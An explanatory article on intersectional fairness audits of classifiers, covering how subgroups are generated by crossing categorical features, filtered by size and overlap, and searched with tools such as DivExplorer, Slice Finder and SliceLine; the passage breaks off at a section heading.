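# Finding audit subgroups automatically by crossing categorical features, with limits on size and overlap

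## What is an audit subgroup, and why can single protected groups hide unfairness?

A fairness audit checks whether a finished model treats some groups of people worse than others. The model is usually a classifier, a program that takes a description of a person and returns one of two decisions, such as shortlist or reject. The auditor doesn't change the classifier and works from a table in which each row holds one person's features, the classifier's decision and, if it was recorded, the correct answer. Many features, such as sex, age band and type of contract, are categorical, meaning that they take one value from a short list.

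Most auditors compare groups chosen in advance, usually by protected attributes, which are personal characteristics, such as race or sex, on which law or policy forbids discrimination. A program can instead generate the groups by crossing features, which means combining their values. Everyone who shares a combination, such as "female and temporary contract", forms a subgroup, which some papers call a slice. The program then discards subgroups that are too small or that largely overlap with one it has already kept. No single paper seems to have introduced this whole procedure. Its parts come from subgroup discovery (a branch of data mining used to find describable parts of a dataset where some quantity is unusual), from the debugging of machine learning models, and from research on intersectional fairness, which concerns people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

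### Four rates and a disparity

Suppose a classifier has screened 100 job applicants, and a panel of experts has separately judged which were qualified. The numbers are invented.

| | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not qualified | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the classifier accepts, here 50 of 100 (50%). The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it accepts, here 10 of 40 (25%). The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects, here 20 of 60 (33%). The error rate is the share of all applicants whom it wrongly accepts or rejects, here 30 of 100 (30%).

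The selection rate is the only measure here that doesn't need the panel's verdicts, so it is suitable where correct answers are missing or untrustworthy, as Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. However, even a classifier that never made a mistake would have unequal selection rates if one group had a larger share of qualified people than another. The error rate doesn't distinguish between types of mistake, so two groups can both have a rate of 30% when the mistakes are mostly wrongful rejections in one and mostly wrongful acceptances in the other.

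Now suppose that 20 of the 100 applicants are women on temporary contracts, and that the classifier accepts 4 of the 12 qualified ones and 1 of the 8 others. Their selection rate is 25% and their false negative rate is 67%. A disparity is the difference between a subgroup's value on a metric and a reference value. With all 100 applicants as the reference, this subgroup has a disparity of −25 percentage points in selection rate and about +33 points in false negative rate. Its false positive rate is 12.5%, half the overall rate, so the classifier errs in these women's favour less often than it does for applicants overall.

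Auditors have to state what they compare a group with, because the choice changes the gap. The classifier accepts 45 of the other 80 applicants, or 56%, and the same women trail them by 31 points. Grazioso and colleagues use the largest gap between any two groups. In American hiring, auditors often divide a group's selection rate by that of the best-treated group and treat a result below 0.80 as a warning sign (the "four-fifths rule").

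A disparity is also different from discrimination, which is a legal finding. According to Grazioso and colleagues, a statistical disparity may be enough under European Union law to shift the burden of proof to whoever made the decisions, but courts still decide whether the disadvantage was justified.

### Auditing with hand-chosen groups

A conventional audit starts from a list of protected attributes. United States employment law, for example, forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (from 40 upwards), disability and genetic information (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*). The auditor takes the attributes recorded in the data, often just sex and race, computes a rate for each group and compares them. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) gives three established forms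 of this comparison: the four-fifths rule, the impact ratios that New York City requires for certain hiring tools, and Aequitas, an audit toolkit that compares disparities with set thresholds.

Auditors sometimes put a combination such as "black women" on the list, but this does not seem to be the usual practice. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, report that most audits of language models examine one identity at a time. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, make the same complaint about clinical prediction models.

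### The classifier that accepts black men and white women

The standard demonstration of what single-attribute comparisons can miss comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their imagined population is half black and half white, half male and half female, with race and sex independent of each other, so that each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of it. The classifier accepts every black man and every white woman, and nobody else. Its selection rates are these:

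| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares selection rates finds 50% for men, women, black people and white people. But the classifier accepts every black man and white woman, and rejects every black woman and white man. Comparing error rates by sex or by race doesn't reveal the problem either. If the correct answers are coin flips unrelated to race or sex, the false positive rate is also 50% for each sex and each race, but 0% or 100% in every combination.

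Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after drawing electoral districts to fix the result in advance. Although the name suggests intent, they also allow for inadvertent cases, and these may well occur in classifiers.

The arithmetic behind the example is that of a weighted average. For men it reads:

selection rate of men = (share of men who are black × selection rate of black men) + (share of men who are white × selection rate of white men)

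which gives 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50%. Two averages can agree while the numbers inside them differ wildly. The reverse cannot happen: if all four combinations have the same rate, every average of them has that rate as well. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) states the general rule, that parity across all full combinations guarantees parity on each single attribute and on every smaller set of attributes. So an auditor who finds exact parity in the full crossing has no need to check sex and race separately, whereas parity on sex and on race settles nothing about the crossing.

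### Does this happen outside the textbook?

Exact cancellation is rare, but researchers have measured something close to it. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They drew work experience, education and skills at random and used names to signal sex and race. Black candidates scored only 0.074 points below white ones, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. But compared with white men, black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 higher and black men 0.303 lower. If the groups are equal in size, the two black groups average +0.038 and the two white groups +0.112 relative to white men, which gives the race gap of 0.074. An audit by race alone would have averaged away most of the penalty for black men, which is about four times as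 large as that gap.

These effects are small on a 100-point scale, but with a hiring cut-off of 80 points they lowered black men's chance of passing by 1.4 percentage points and raised black women's by 1.7. The model is long out of date. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), a later summary by the same researchers, extends the pattern to four other models of that generation, all since replaced. The result is therefore better evidence of how averages behave than of how current systems score résumés.

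Wilson and Caliskan ran 27 résumé-ranking tests, one for each pairing of three language models with nine occupations. Names associated with men were favoured in 51.9% of the tests and those associated with women in 11.1%, so an audit by sex alone would find that the models favour men. That finding would be wrong for black men, whose names were never favoured over white men's and were favoured over black women's in only 14.8% of tests.

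A large disparity in one part of the data can also go unnoticed when it is averaged with small ones elsewhere. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where analysts search a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among people aged 46 to 55, however, the shortlisting rate was 13.3% for men and 10.4% for women. The gap was narrower in the younger age bands. This example does not isolate the effect of crossing features, because the parity is in hiring while the gap is in shortlisting, and because people and software produce the decisions together. A cleaner comparison from the same audit uses only shortlisting rates, which were 9.00% for women and 11.87% for men for full-time jobs, and 12.12% for women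 and 11.74% for men for part-time jobs. Working hours are not a protected attribute, so an auditor who started from the legal list would have had no particular reason to split the data by them.

A bad result for a crossed subgroup may be only two single-attribute effects added together. Rahul and colleagues imagine a model that adds three points to a person's anxiety score for being a woman and four to the depression score for being Muslim. A Muslim woman's scores are then five points from the reference in total (the two shifts are at right angles, so Pythagoras applies). That is more than either identity produces by itself, even though the identities do not interact. In the example of Kearns and colleagues, sex and race have no effect separately, and the whole effect comes from their interaction. The additive case is still bad for the people concerned, but a single-attribute audit would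 have given some warning of it.

Disparities between subgroups can also arise by chance. Souligne and Subbian re-examined two published clinical models and found larger disparities when they crossed race and gender than when they used either attribute alone. But most of the disparities were about as large as random group membership would produce.

### How fine can a group be?

Crossing two attributes can expose unfairness that a single attribute hides, but Kearns and colleagues show why an audit can't keep splitting people into groups without limit. Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. In the hiring table above, the 30 misclassified applicants have an error rate of 100%, against 30% for all applicants. Every imperfect classifier has such a group, so finding one doesn't help distinguish a fair classifier from an unfair one.

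This set doesn't qualify because the auditor defined it by the classifier's errors, after the fact. Nobody could say whether the next applicant belongs to it until the classifier had already got that applicant wrong. Kearns and colleagues liken this to overfitting, which means fitting a rule to chance patterns in one dataset. A hundred people can form more than 10^30 different sets, and some of them will look badly treated whatever the classifier does.

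Their remedy is to fix in advance a family of rules that may define a group, and to keep the family simple enough that a large sample gives reliable estimates for all its groups at once. One such family is conjunctions of feature values, such as "female and aged 46 to 55". Kearns and colleagues also use weighted sums of attributes with a cut-off, which can describe more groups but are harder to read. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, prefer conjunctions for audits because anyone repairing the model needs to know which subgroup is affected. A conjunction identifies a single subgroup, whereas a weighted sum may combine parts of several. A conjunction of a few values also applies to people not yet in the table.

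This leaves open how many features to cross. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that the theory sets no limit, and points out that ordinary survey categories for religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation already yield over a thousand combinations. The objection seems right to me in principle.

 The limits on size and overlap are a practical answer to it, and they do not say which groups matter morally.

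### The procedure in four steps

1. Cross. The program combines the values of the chosen categorical features into candidate subgroups, usually up to some maximum number of features at a time. The candidates multiply quickly: Němeček and colleagues count 1,229 for a census dataset with four attributes and about 56 million for one with twelve, and Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing over such conjunctions is computationally hard in the worst case.

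2. Filter by size. The number or share of records in a subgroup is its support, and the program drops any subgroup below a minimum support. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) gives the reason: as subgroups get finer, the uncertainty of each estimated disparity comes to exceed the disparity itself. Galdón-Clavell likewise left combinations below a minimum support out of the Barcelona results. (Kearns and colleagues use no cut-off and instead multiply each disparity by the subgroup's share of the population.) The people in a dropped subgroup may still be badly treated; the data are too thin to tell.

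3. Filter by overlap. Two subgroups overlap to the extent that they contain the same records. If nearly everyone aged 16 to 25 in the table is single, then "aged 16 to 25" and "aged 16 to 25 and single" are almost the same people, and the program keeps only one of them.

4. Measure. For each remaining subgroup the auditor computes the chosen metric, subtracts the reference value and reports the disparity together with the support. This is the only step that needs the classifier's decisions, provided that the auditor has set the two filters without looking at them.

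## How are subgroups generated by crossing categorical features?

An auditor can cross features in two ways. The full cross-product creates one cell for each combination of values across all features. Sex and type of contract, with two values each, produce four cells, such as "female and temporary contract", and each person falls in exactly one. The auditor can instead use every combination of some or all of the features, which keeps the four cells and adds four broader subgroups: "female", "male", "temporary contract" and "permanent contract". These eight subgroups overlap heavily, and a woman on a temporary contract belongs to three of them. In general, a person with k recorded features belongs to 2^k − 1 subgroups, because a subgroup's definition can include or omit each feature but must include at least one. With ten features, that is 1,023 subgroups per person.

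In theory, checking the full cells is enough, because exact parity there carries over to every broader subgroup, as described earlier. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for approximate parity. The largest ratio between any two groups' chances of the same decision cannot grow when the auditor leaves a feature out. In the paper's university admissions example, the highest rejection rate is 4.5 times the lowest across the four combinations of race and gender, 2.4 times across races and 1.3 times across genders.

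Many cells are nearly empty. There may be enough data to measure a disparity among all women on temporary contracts even if each cell within that subgroup, defined by a value for every feature, holds only a handful of people. This is the main reason to audit the broader combinations too.

### How many subgroups are there?

If feature i has v_i values, the counts are:

full cells = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_p

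all combinations = (v₁ + 1) × (v₂ + 1) × … × (v_p + 1) − 1

The extra 1 in each bracket accounts for the option of leaving that feature open. The final −1 removes the case where every feature is open, which is the whole population. Ten features with five values each give 9,765,625 full cells and 60,466,175 combinations.

Published counts are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses all combinations of two races, two sexes and three age bands in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among American defendants, which gives 3 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 35 subgroups. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) gives the count of 1,229 mentioned earlier, for Californian income data with four features. The formula gives 2,309 for those features. The difference equals the number of full cells, 1,080, so the paper's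 count appears to leave these out. *Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers* (La Cava and Moore, 2020) lists only the single values before any crossing.

| Dataset | Source | Records | Features | What the count includes | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* | 4,966 | 3 | All combinations | 35 |
| Californian incomes | Němeček and colleagues | 195,665 | 4 | Combinations with a feature left open | 1,229 |
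| Residents of Hawaii and Maine | Němeček and colleagues | 13,837 | 14 | Combinations with a feature left open | 5,772,124,799 |
| School students | La Cava and Moore | 395 | 5 | Single values | 22 |
| Crime rates in communities | La Cava and Moore | 1,994 | 18 | Single values | 1,563 |

Crossing the 22 values in the student data would produce between 1,214 and 4,499 combinations, depending on how the values divide among the five features. That would be several times as many subgroups as students.

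Most of the 5.8 billion subgroups for Hawaii and Maine must be empty. Each resident belongs to 2^14 − 1 = 16,383 subgroups, so 13,837 residents can occupy at most about 227 million, or 4% of the total. The formulas therefore give an upper limit on the number of subgroups an audit will find in real data. Even so, *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) suggests that European audits may need to account for several thousand subgroups.

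### Limiting how many features a subgroup combines

The easiest way to shrink the list is to cap the number of features per subgroup. With ten features of five values each, the number of subgroups that use exactly j features is the number of ways to choose j of the ten features, times 5^j. Adding these counts for every j up to the cap gives the total. For a dataset of 10,000 people, the last column below shows the average size of the narrowest subgroups allowed, which are those that use the maximum number of features.

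| Most features combined | Subgroups | People per narrowest subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,175 | 400 |
| 3 | 16,175 | 80 |
| 4 | 147,425 | 16 |
| 10 | 60,466,175 | 0.001 |

A cap of three removes more than 99.9% of the combinations, most of which would have been too small to audit. It also keeps descriptions short. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) consider shorter descriptions easier to interpret, so Slice Finder, their tool in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, starts with single conditions and adds one at a time, although it has no fixed cap.

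A cap on the number of features means that the audit can miss disparities that appear only when more features are combined. The example of the classifier that accepts only black men and white women extends to three features. Suppose that sex, race and age band each split the population in half, independently of one another, and that the classifier accepts people who have an odd number of the traits "female", "black" and "young". Every subgroup defined by one or two features then has a selection rate of 50%, while every subgroup defined by all three has a rate of 0% or 100%. An auditor with a cap of two would find no disparity. The same construction works for any cap, as long as there is at least one more feature than the cap allows. The example is artificial, though, and I expect real disparities to show up at least slightly in broader subgroups.

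### Which features go in?

Many auditors cross only protected attributes, but they still have to judge which attributes to include. Němeček and colleagues include military service, because some laws forbid discrimination against veterans, and whether a woman gave birth in the past year, because employers may discriminate against women they expect to have children. The crossed features do not have to be inputs to the model. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, the protected attributes define the subgroups but are never given to the classifiers.

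Slice Finder instead crosses every feature in the table, so nobody has to name the sensitive ones in advance. In a census example from Chung and colleagues, an income classifier did worse on people with doctorates than on any other group they list. An audit restricted to protected attributes would not have formed that group. However, crossing every feature produces a much longer list of groups, many of which will have no obvious connection to discrimination.

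A compromise is to require at least one protected attribute and at least one feature that describes the situation. *CIFA* (2026), a framework for auditing face analysis, crosses race, gender and age with features of the visual context. In hiring, an auditor could cross sex (two values) and age band (three) with type of contract (two) and working hours (two). The protected attributes give 11 combinations and the job features give 8, which makes 11 × 8 = 88 mixed subgroups. The Barcelona disparity in full-time shortlisting, described earlier, affects a mixed subgroup of this kind.

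### Turning ages and incomes into categories

Auditors need to bin numeric features, or cut their ranges into intervals, before crossing them. Equal-width bins span the same number of years or dollars, while equal-frequency bins hold about the same number of people. Auditors can also set the boundaries by hand. Boundaries can differ even within one paper. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* starts the second age band at 25 for COMPAS and at 30 for a German credit dataset, so a 27-year-old is in the middle band for COMPAS but the youngest band for the German data.

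Moving a single boundary changes which subgroups exist. Suppose that a classifier accepts 50 of 100 job applicants, and that their ages are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Age | Applicants | Accepted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 25–29 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 30–64 | 60 | 34 | 57% |

With one age boundary at 25, the subgroup "under 25" has 20 people and a disparity of −30 percentage points. Moving the boundary to 30 replaces it with "under 30", which has 40 people, a selection rate of 40% and a disparity of only −10 points. If the auditor requires at least 25 people per subgroup, the boundary at 25 leaves the badly treated subgroup out of the results, while the boundary at 30 understates the disparity for people under 25. Moving the boundary also changes every crossed subgroup that uses age, such as "female and under 25". An auditor could abuse this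 by trying boundaries until a disparity appears or disappears.

Boundaries also affect who ends up in each bin. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) measures a bin's bias as the difference between a group's share of the bin and its share of the whole dataset. If a racial group makes up 30% of applicants and 45% of the lowest income bin, that bin has a bias of 15 percentage points. The paper aims to keep the largest bias below a set limit while making the bins as equal in size as possible. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) addresses the stricter problem of giving every bin the same mix of groups.

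This method helps an audit by spreading each group more evenly over the bins, so fewer crossed subgroups are tiny. But it places boundaries according to who is in the data, and the classifier may start treating people differently at another income. I don't think balanced bins solve the problem in the age example.

### Rare categories and missing values

Some categorical features have too many values to cross usefully. Němeček and colleagues group 221 places of birth into six categories by continent. This reduces the number of combinations the formula gives for the Californian income data from 73,259 to 2,309. Slice Finder keeps the most frequent values and puts the rest into an "other values" bucket, which works for any feature but may combine people who have nothing in common except that their values are rare. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* goes furthest and reduces native country to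 "US" and "non-US" in the Adult census dataset. If a model treats immigrants from one country badly and those from another well, the two effects can cancel out in the merged category, just as they can within a single protected group.

Missing values get less attention. The simplest approach is to delete any row that has one, which *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* does for the Adult dataset. A person with no recorded occupation then disappears from every subgroup, including those defined only by sex and age. This could bias the audit if the model treats people with incomplete records worst. An auditor can keep these people by adding "not recorded" as a value of the feature, and can then check whether the model penalises people for gaps in their records. The resulting subgroup can be hard to interpret, since people leave a question blank for different reasons.

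### What combinations cannot describe

A combination joins its conditions with "and", so it can't describe people who meet one condition or another. If a classifier rejects applicants who are under 25 or over 60, the audit can report two subgroups but not the single group "under 25 or over 60". No single combination describes "black men or white women" either. Two separate reports may be good enough for a reader, but each part has fewer people than the whole, so one or both could fall below the minimum size.

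According to *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026), most methods avoid such unions because there are too many to search. The COMPAS features above give 35 combinations, but their 12 full cells can form 4,095 unions. Methods that avoid unions can miss the most unusual group of a given minimum size, because the same paper proves that this group may consist of several separate pieces of the population.

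Some unions add relatively few combinations. An auditor can allow "not" conditions, so that "not married" covers single, divorced and widowed people, or can merge neighbouring bins. Ten age bins contain 55 unbroken ranges, counting the full range, so age would have 55 options in the formula instead of 11. The number of combinations would grow about fivefold, and the audit could test "aged 20 to 39" even if each bin covered a decade.

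### Leaving continuous features unbinned

Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, removes the need for bins by letting the data determine where to split a feature. To check age, FairTree sorts people from youngest to oldest and computes each person's error R, the prediction minus the correct value. It then adds up the errors in that order, after subtracting the average error R̄ from each:

W(k) = [(R₁ − R̄) + (R₂ − R̄) + … + (R_k − R̄)] / (σ√n)

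Here n is the number of people and σ is the standard deviation of their errors. If the errors are unrelated to age, W stays fairly close to zero. If the model scores everyone under 25 too low, W falls until age 25 and then climbs back. FairTree flags the feature when W's largest distance from zero passes a critical value (1.358 for a 5% false alarm rate on one feature), and splits the data at the age where W is farthest from zero. It then repeats the process within each part. When it tests several features, it uses a stricter threshold. A second running total, of squared errors, detects ages at which the predictions are less consistent.

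Debelak tested the effect of binning by adding an artificial error to an income model's predictions for everyone under 25. With ages in decade bins, FairTree placed the break at 35 because one bin contained both affected and unaffected people. SliceLine, an established program for finding badly predicted slices, missed the error in the binned data and reported the slice "male" instead.

Debelak also ran 200 simulations in which the model's errors changed at age 15. FairTree found the right feature in every run, while SliceLine, which received ages in four bins, found it in 2%. Most of this gain seems to come from FairTree's statistical test rather than from avoiding bins, because a version of FairTree with a different test also worked without bins and succeeded in only 4% of runs. The decade-bin experiment is more convincing evidence on binning, since it uses the same method and changes only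 the bins.

FairTree does not replace crossing. It needs correct answers, so as it stands it cannot audit selection rates in data that lacks them. It also splits on one feature at a time and stops if no single feature shows a difference. In the example of black men and white women, if the correct answers are coin flips, the errors have the same average and spread for both sexes and both races. FairTree would therefore stop before its first split, whereas an audit that crosses sex with race would find the disparity.

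## How can an audit search so many combinations?

A small audit doesn't need a search method. The hiring example with sex, age band, type of contract and working hours has 107 combinations, and a program can count the people in each one and compute every disparity almost instantly. The twelve-feature census dataset has about 56 million combinations and 138,554 records, so checking every record against every combination would take nearly 8 trillion comparisons. Search methods avoid most of this work by skipping combinations, and they differ mainly in their rules for skipping.

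### The lattice of subgroups

Researchers picture the combinations as a lattice, a diagram with the whole population at the top. The first level below holds single feature values, such as "female", and each further level adds one value. "Female and temporary contract" is on the second level, below its two parents, "female" and "temporary contract". Its refinements, such as "female, temporary contract and under 30", are further down.

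Adding a condition to a subgroup can remove people but not bring any in, so support never increases. Once a subgroup falls below the minimum support, all its refinements are also too small, and a program can skip them without counting their members. Apriori, an algorithm from 1994, uses this property to find sets of products that many shoppers buy together, which is called frequent-itemset mining. An audit can use the same algorithm with people in place of shopping baskets and feature values in place of products.

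In this invented example, 100 job applicants have three recorded features, and the auditor requires at least 20 people per subgroup. The row and column headings give the size of each single-value subgroup, and each cell gives the number of applicants with both values.

| | Temporary (30) | Permanent (70) | Under 30 (40) | 30 and over (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (45) | 20 | 25 | 18 | 27 |
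| Men (55) | 10 | 45 | 22 | 33 |
| Under 30 (40) | 19 | 21 | | |
| 30 and over (60) | 11 | 49 | | |

1. The program counts the six single values. The smallest has 30 people, so all six stay.

2. It joins them into 12 pairs and counts those. Four pairs have fewer than 20 people and drop out: men on temporary contracts, women under 30, and both age groups on temporary contracts.

3. It considers the eight combinations of three values, but counts one only if all three of its parents are still on the list. "Female, temporary contract and under 30" fails this check because there are only 18 women under 30. Four other combinations fail in the same way. The program counts the remaining three and finds 19 women aged 30 and over on permanent contracts, 15 men under 30 on permanent contracts and 30 men aged 30 and over on permanent contracts. Only the last of these is large enough.

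The program has counted 21 subgroups instead of 26. That saving is barely worthwhile, but it grows quickly with more features. With ten features of five values each, if a pair of values defines a subgroup that is too small, the program can skip its 6^8 − 1 = 1,679,615 refinements.

*SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) gives an extreme example, a search of 192 million records from the advertising company Criteo. The 39 features had about 75.6 million distinct values, but only 209 appeared in at least 1% of the records, the minimum for the search. That left 1,209 pairs to examine and 13,248 candidate subgroups defined by six conditions. The search took 42 minutes on a cluster of computers.

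Support pruning is much less effective when features are strongly correlated. If 20 features all take their most common value for the same half of the population, those values form 1,048,575 combinations. Each combination contains at least half the population, so no reasonable minimum support would remove any of them.

### Disparities do not shrink in the same way

A program can't safely skip the refinements of a subgroup just because the classifier treats that subgroup fairly, since a disparity can grow, shrink or change sign as conditions are added. In the example of the classifier that accepts only black men and white women, a program that stopped after the first level would miss all the disparities.

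*Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) therefore uses only support to decide which combinations to skip. Its method, which they developed into the tool DivExplorer, finds every subgroup above the minimum support and measures its "divergence", or disparity relative to the whole dataset.

To measure false positive rates, for instance, the program gives each unqualified applicant an outcome of 1 if the classifier accepted them and 0 if it rejected them, and ignores the qualified applicants. As it counts a subgroup's members, it also adds up their outcomes and counts how many members have one. Dividing the total by that count gives the subgroup's rate, so computing the disparities takes little more work than counting the members. According to Pastor and colleagues, the program can process 100,000 subgroups in about a dozen seconds.

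In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate was 9% overall but 68% for men under 25 with more than three prior offences, a divergence of 59 percentage points. The program can also estimate how much each of the three conditions contributes to this divergence. It adds the conditions in every possible order and averages how much the divergence changes when each one is added (this average is the condition's Shapley value). Age and prior offences contributed similar amounts, and being male contributed little. The calculation needs the divergence of every broader version of the subgroup. Support pruning keeps all of these whenever it keeps the subgroup, because a broader version is never smaller.

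Exhaustive mining seems the best match for the four-step procedure, because the list of subgroups doesn't depend on the classifier's decisions. The other methods below all use the classifier's results to guide the search, but they can handle more features or return a shorter list.

### Slice Finder stops at the first problem

Slice Finder, the tool by Chung and colleagues mentioned earlier, looks for a few large subgroups on which a model performs badly. It starts from each person's loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the correct answer. It then compares a subgroup's average loss with that of everyone else and expresses the difference in standard deviations, which gives an effect size. The user chooses a minimum effect size and the number of subgroups to return, k. The search then runs as follows:

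1. Compute the effect size of every single-value subgroup. Put those below the minimum on a list of unproblematic subgroups.

2. Sort the others by fewest conditions, then by largest size, then by largest effect size. Test them in that order for statistical significance (a later section explains the test). Report each subgroup that passes and move the rest to the unproblematic list.

3. Stop as soon as there are k reported subgroups.

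4. Otherwise, add one condition to each subgroup on the unproblematic list, leave out any result that lies inside a reported subgroup, and repeat the process one level down.

According to one sentence in the paper, the program expands the problematic subgroups, but in both the pseudocode and the worked example it expands the unproblematic ones. Because Slice Finder keeps expanding subgroups that look unproblematic, it could find the disparity between black men and black women at the second level, provided the auditor scores people by the classifier's decision rather than by its errors.

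The drawback is that the search never examines smaller subgroups within one it has already reported. On census data, the first result was people married to a civilian spouse, who made up 14,065 of about 30,000 records. Slice Finder would then ignore married people with doctorates, however badly the model did on them. Sagadeeva and Boehm object that this rule can hide the subgroups with the largest errors, and Pastor and colleagues make much the same criticism. A short list of broad problems may be what someone debugging a model needs, but an auditor who wants to know which people fare worst also needs the smaller subgroups.

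Slice Finder also has no minimum support. The same census results included two subgroups, of 94 and 67 people, each defined by an exact amount of capital gains. The program relies on its sorting order and significance tests to limit small subgroups, so it cannot skip refinements for being too small.

The program can save time by dividing the effect-size calculations among several processors or by running on a sample. Chung and colleagues report that searching 1/128 of the census data, or roughly 230 people, took about a hundredth of the full search's running time and had an accuracy of 0.88 relative to it. Accuracy here combines precision and recall, calculated from the people the subgroups cover, not from the list of subgroups. The experiment also treated every subgroup as statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that an auditor could rely on such a small sample.

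### SliceLine calculates how bad a refinement could be

SliceLine ranks subgroups by a score that rewards a high average error and penalises small size:

score = α × (ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / |S| − 1)

Here ē_S and |S| are the subgroup's average error and number of records, and ē and n are the same quantities for the whole dataset. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of error relative to size. The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine returns the K subgroups with the highest scores above 0.

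In the hiring example from the first section, the classifier made 9 mistakes for the 20 women on temporary contracts, an error rate of 45% compared with 30% for all 100 applicants. With α = 0.95, which Sagadeeva and Boehm use in most of their experiments, the subgroup scores 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.275. With α = 0.5 it scores −1.75, so SliceLine would not report it.

The paper's default settings are K = 4, α = 0.5 and a minimum support of 32 records or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. The default for α looks like a mistake. At 0.5 the formula simplifies to

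score = 0.5 × (n / |S|) × (subgroup's share of all errors − 1)

and this can never be above 0, because no subgroup can contain more than all of the errors. An auditor has to set α above 0.5 to get any results at all, and above about 0.89 to see the women in this example.

The score can rise or fall as conditions are added, just as a disparity can. But two of its ingredients, the number of people and their total error, can only fall. SliceLine uses them to calculate the highest score that a refinement could possibly reach:

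highest possible score = maximum over s of [α × (n / s × E_S / E − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / s − 1)]

In this formula, s runs from the minimum support to the size of the smallest parent, and E is the total error in the dataset. E_S is the most error that a refinement of size s could contain. It cannot exceed any parent's total error, or s times any parent's largest error for one person.

Suppose the minimum support is 10. The worst possible refinement of "female and temporary contract" would have 10 people and all 9 of the subgroup's mistakes, and would score 1.45 with α = 0.95. If SliceLine has already found K subgroups that score at least 1.45, it can skip every refinement of "female and temporary contract". It also skips refinements that cannot reach the minimum support or a score above 0. None of these rules can discard a subgroup that belongs in the top K, so the result is exact.

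With these rules, SliceLine finished on the Adult census dataset, which has 32,561 records and 14 features, without any cap on the number of conditions, and never took more than 68 seconds on a large server. A version without the rules ran out of memory after four levels on a salary dataset of only 397 records, which Sagadeeva and Boehm had doubled in both rows and columns to create correlations. Even with the rules, correlated features in two larger datasets forced the researchers to cap the search at three or four conditions.

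An auditor can use the same program to examine selection rates by recording an "error" of 1 for each rejection and 0 for each acceptance. The score still favours larger subgroups, so the top-ranked subgroup may not have the highest rejection rate.

### Spreading the work over many machines

*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022) handles datasets too large for one computer. Each machine takes some of the records and, for each person, lists the candidate subgroups they belong to, along with the model's prediction and the correct answer. The system then gathers the entries for each subgroup and computes that subgroup's metric. Empty subgroups require no computation at this stage because they have no entries. The method also works for metrics that are not simple averages over people, such as the share of accepted applicants who are qualified.

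AutoSlicer offers three ways to choose candidates. The batch strategy examines every combination up to the cap. The iterative strategy goes down level by level and, like Slice Finder, skips the refinements of subgroups it has already flagged. The priority strategy first refines the unflagged subgroups that came closest to statistical significance, and limits the number of candidates in each round. With a cap of three conditions, the strategies compared as follows:

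| Dataset | Strategy | Subgroups examined | Subgroups flagged | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Batch | 30,000 | 317 | 168,000 |
| Electricity | Iterative | 23,499 | 327 | 90,600 |
| Electricity | Priority | 15,114 | 302 | 54,900 |
| Census | Batch | 63,861 | 303 | 412,000 |
| Census | Iterative | 29,079 | 316 | 213,000 |
| Census | Priority | 30,308 | 374 | 50,800 |

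The priority strategy was also the only one to finish within eight hours on two larger datasets, one on traffic stops and one on safe driving. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences in the number of flagged subgroups to random resampling in the significance test. That may be right, but a gap as large as 374 against 303 suggests that the list would change noticeably if an auditor ran the program again.

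The priority strategy assumes that bad subgroups tend to have parents that already look somewhat bad. This is probably true in most cases, but in the example of black men and white women, the strategy would put the parents at the back of the queue.

### Divisi searches around a sample of people

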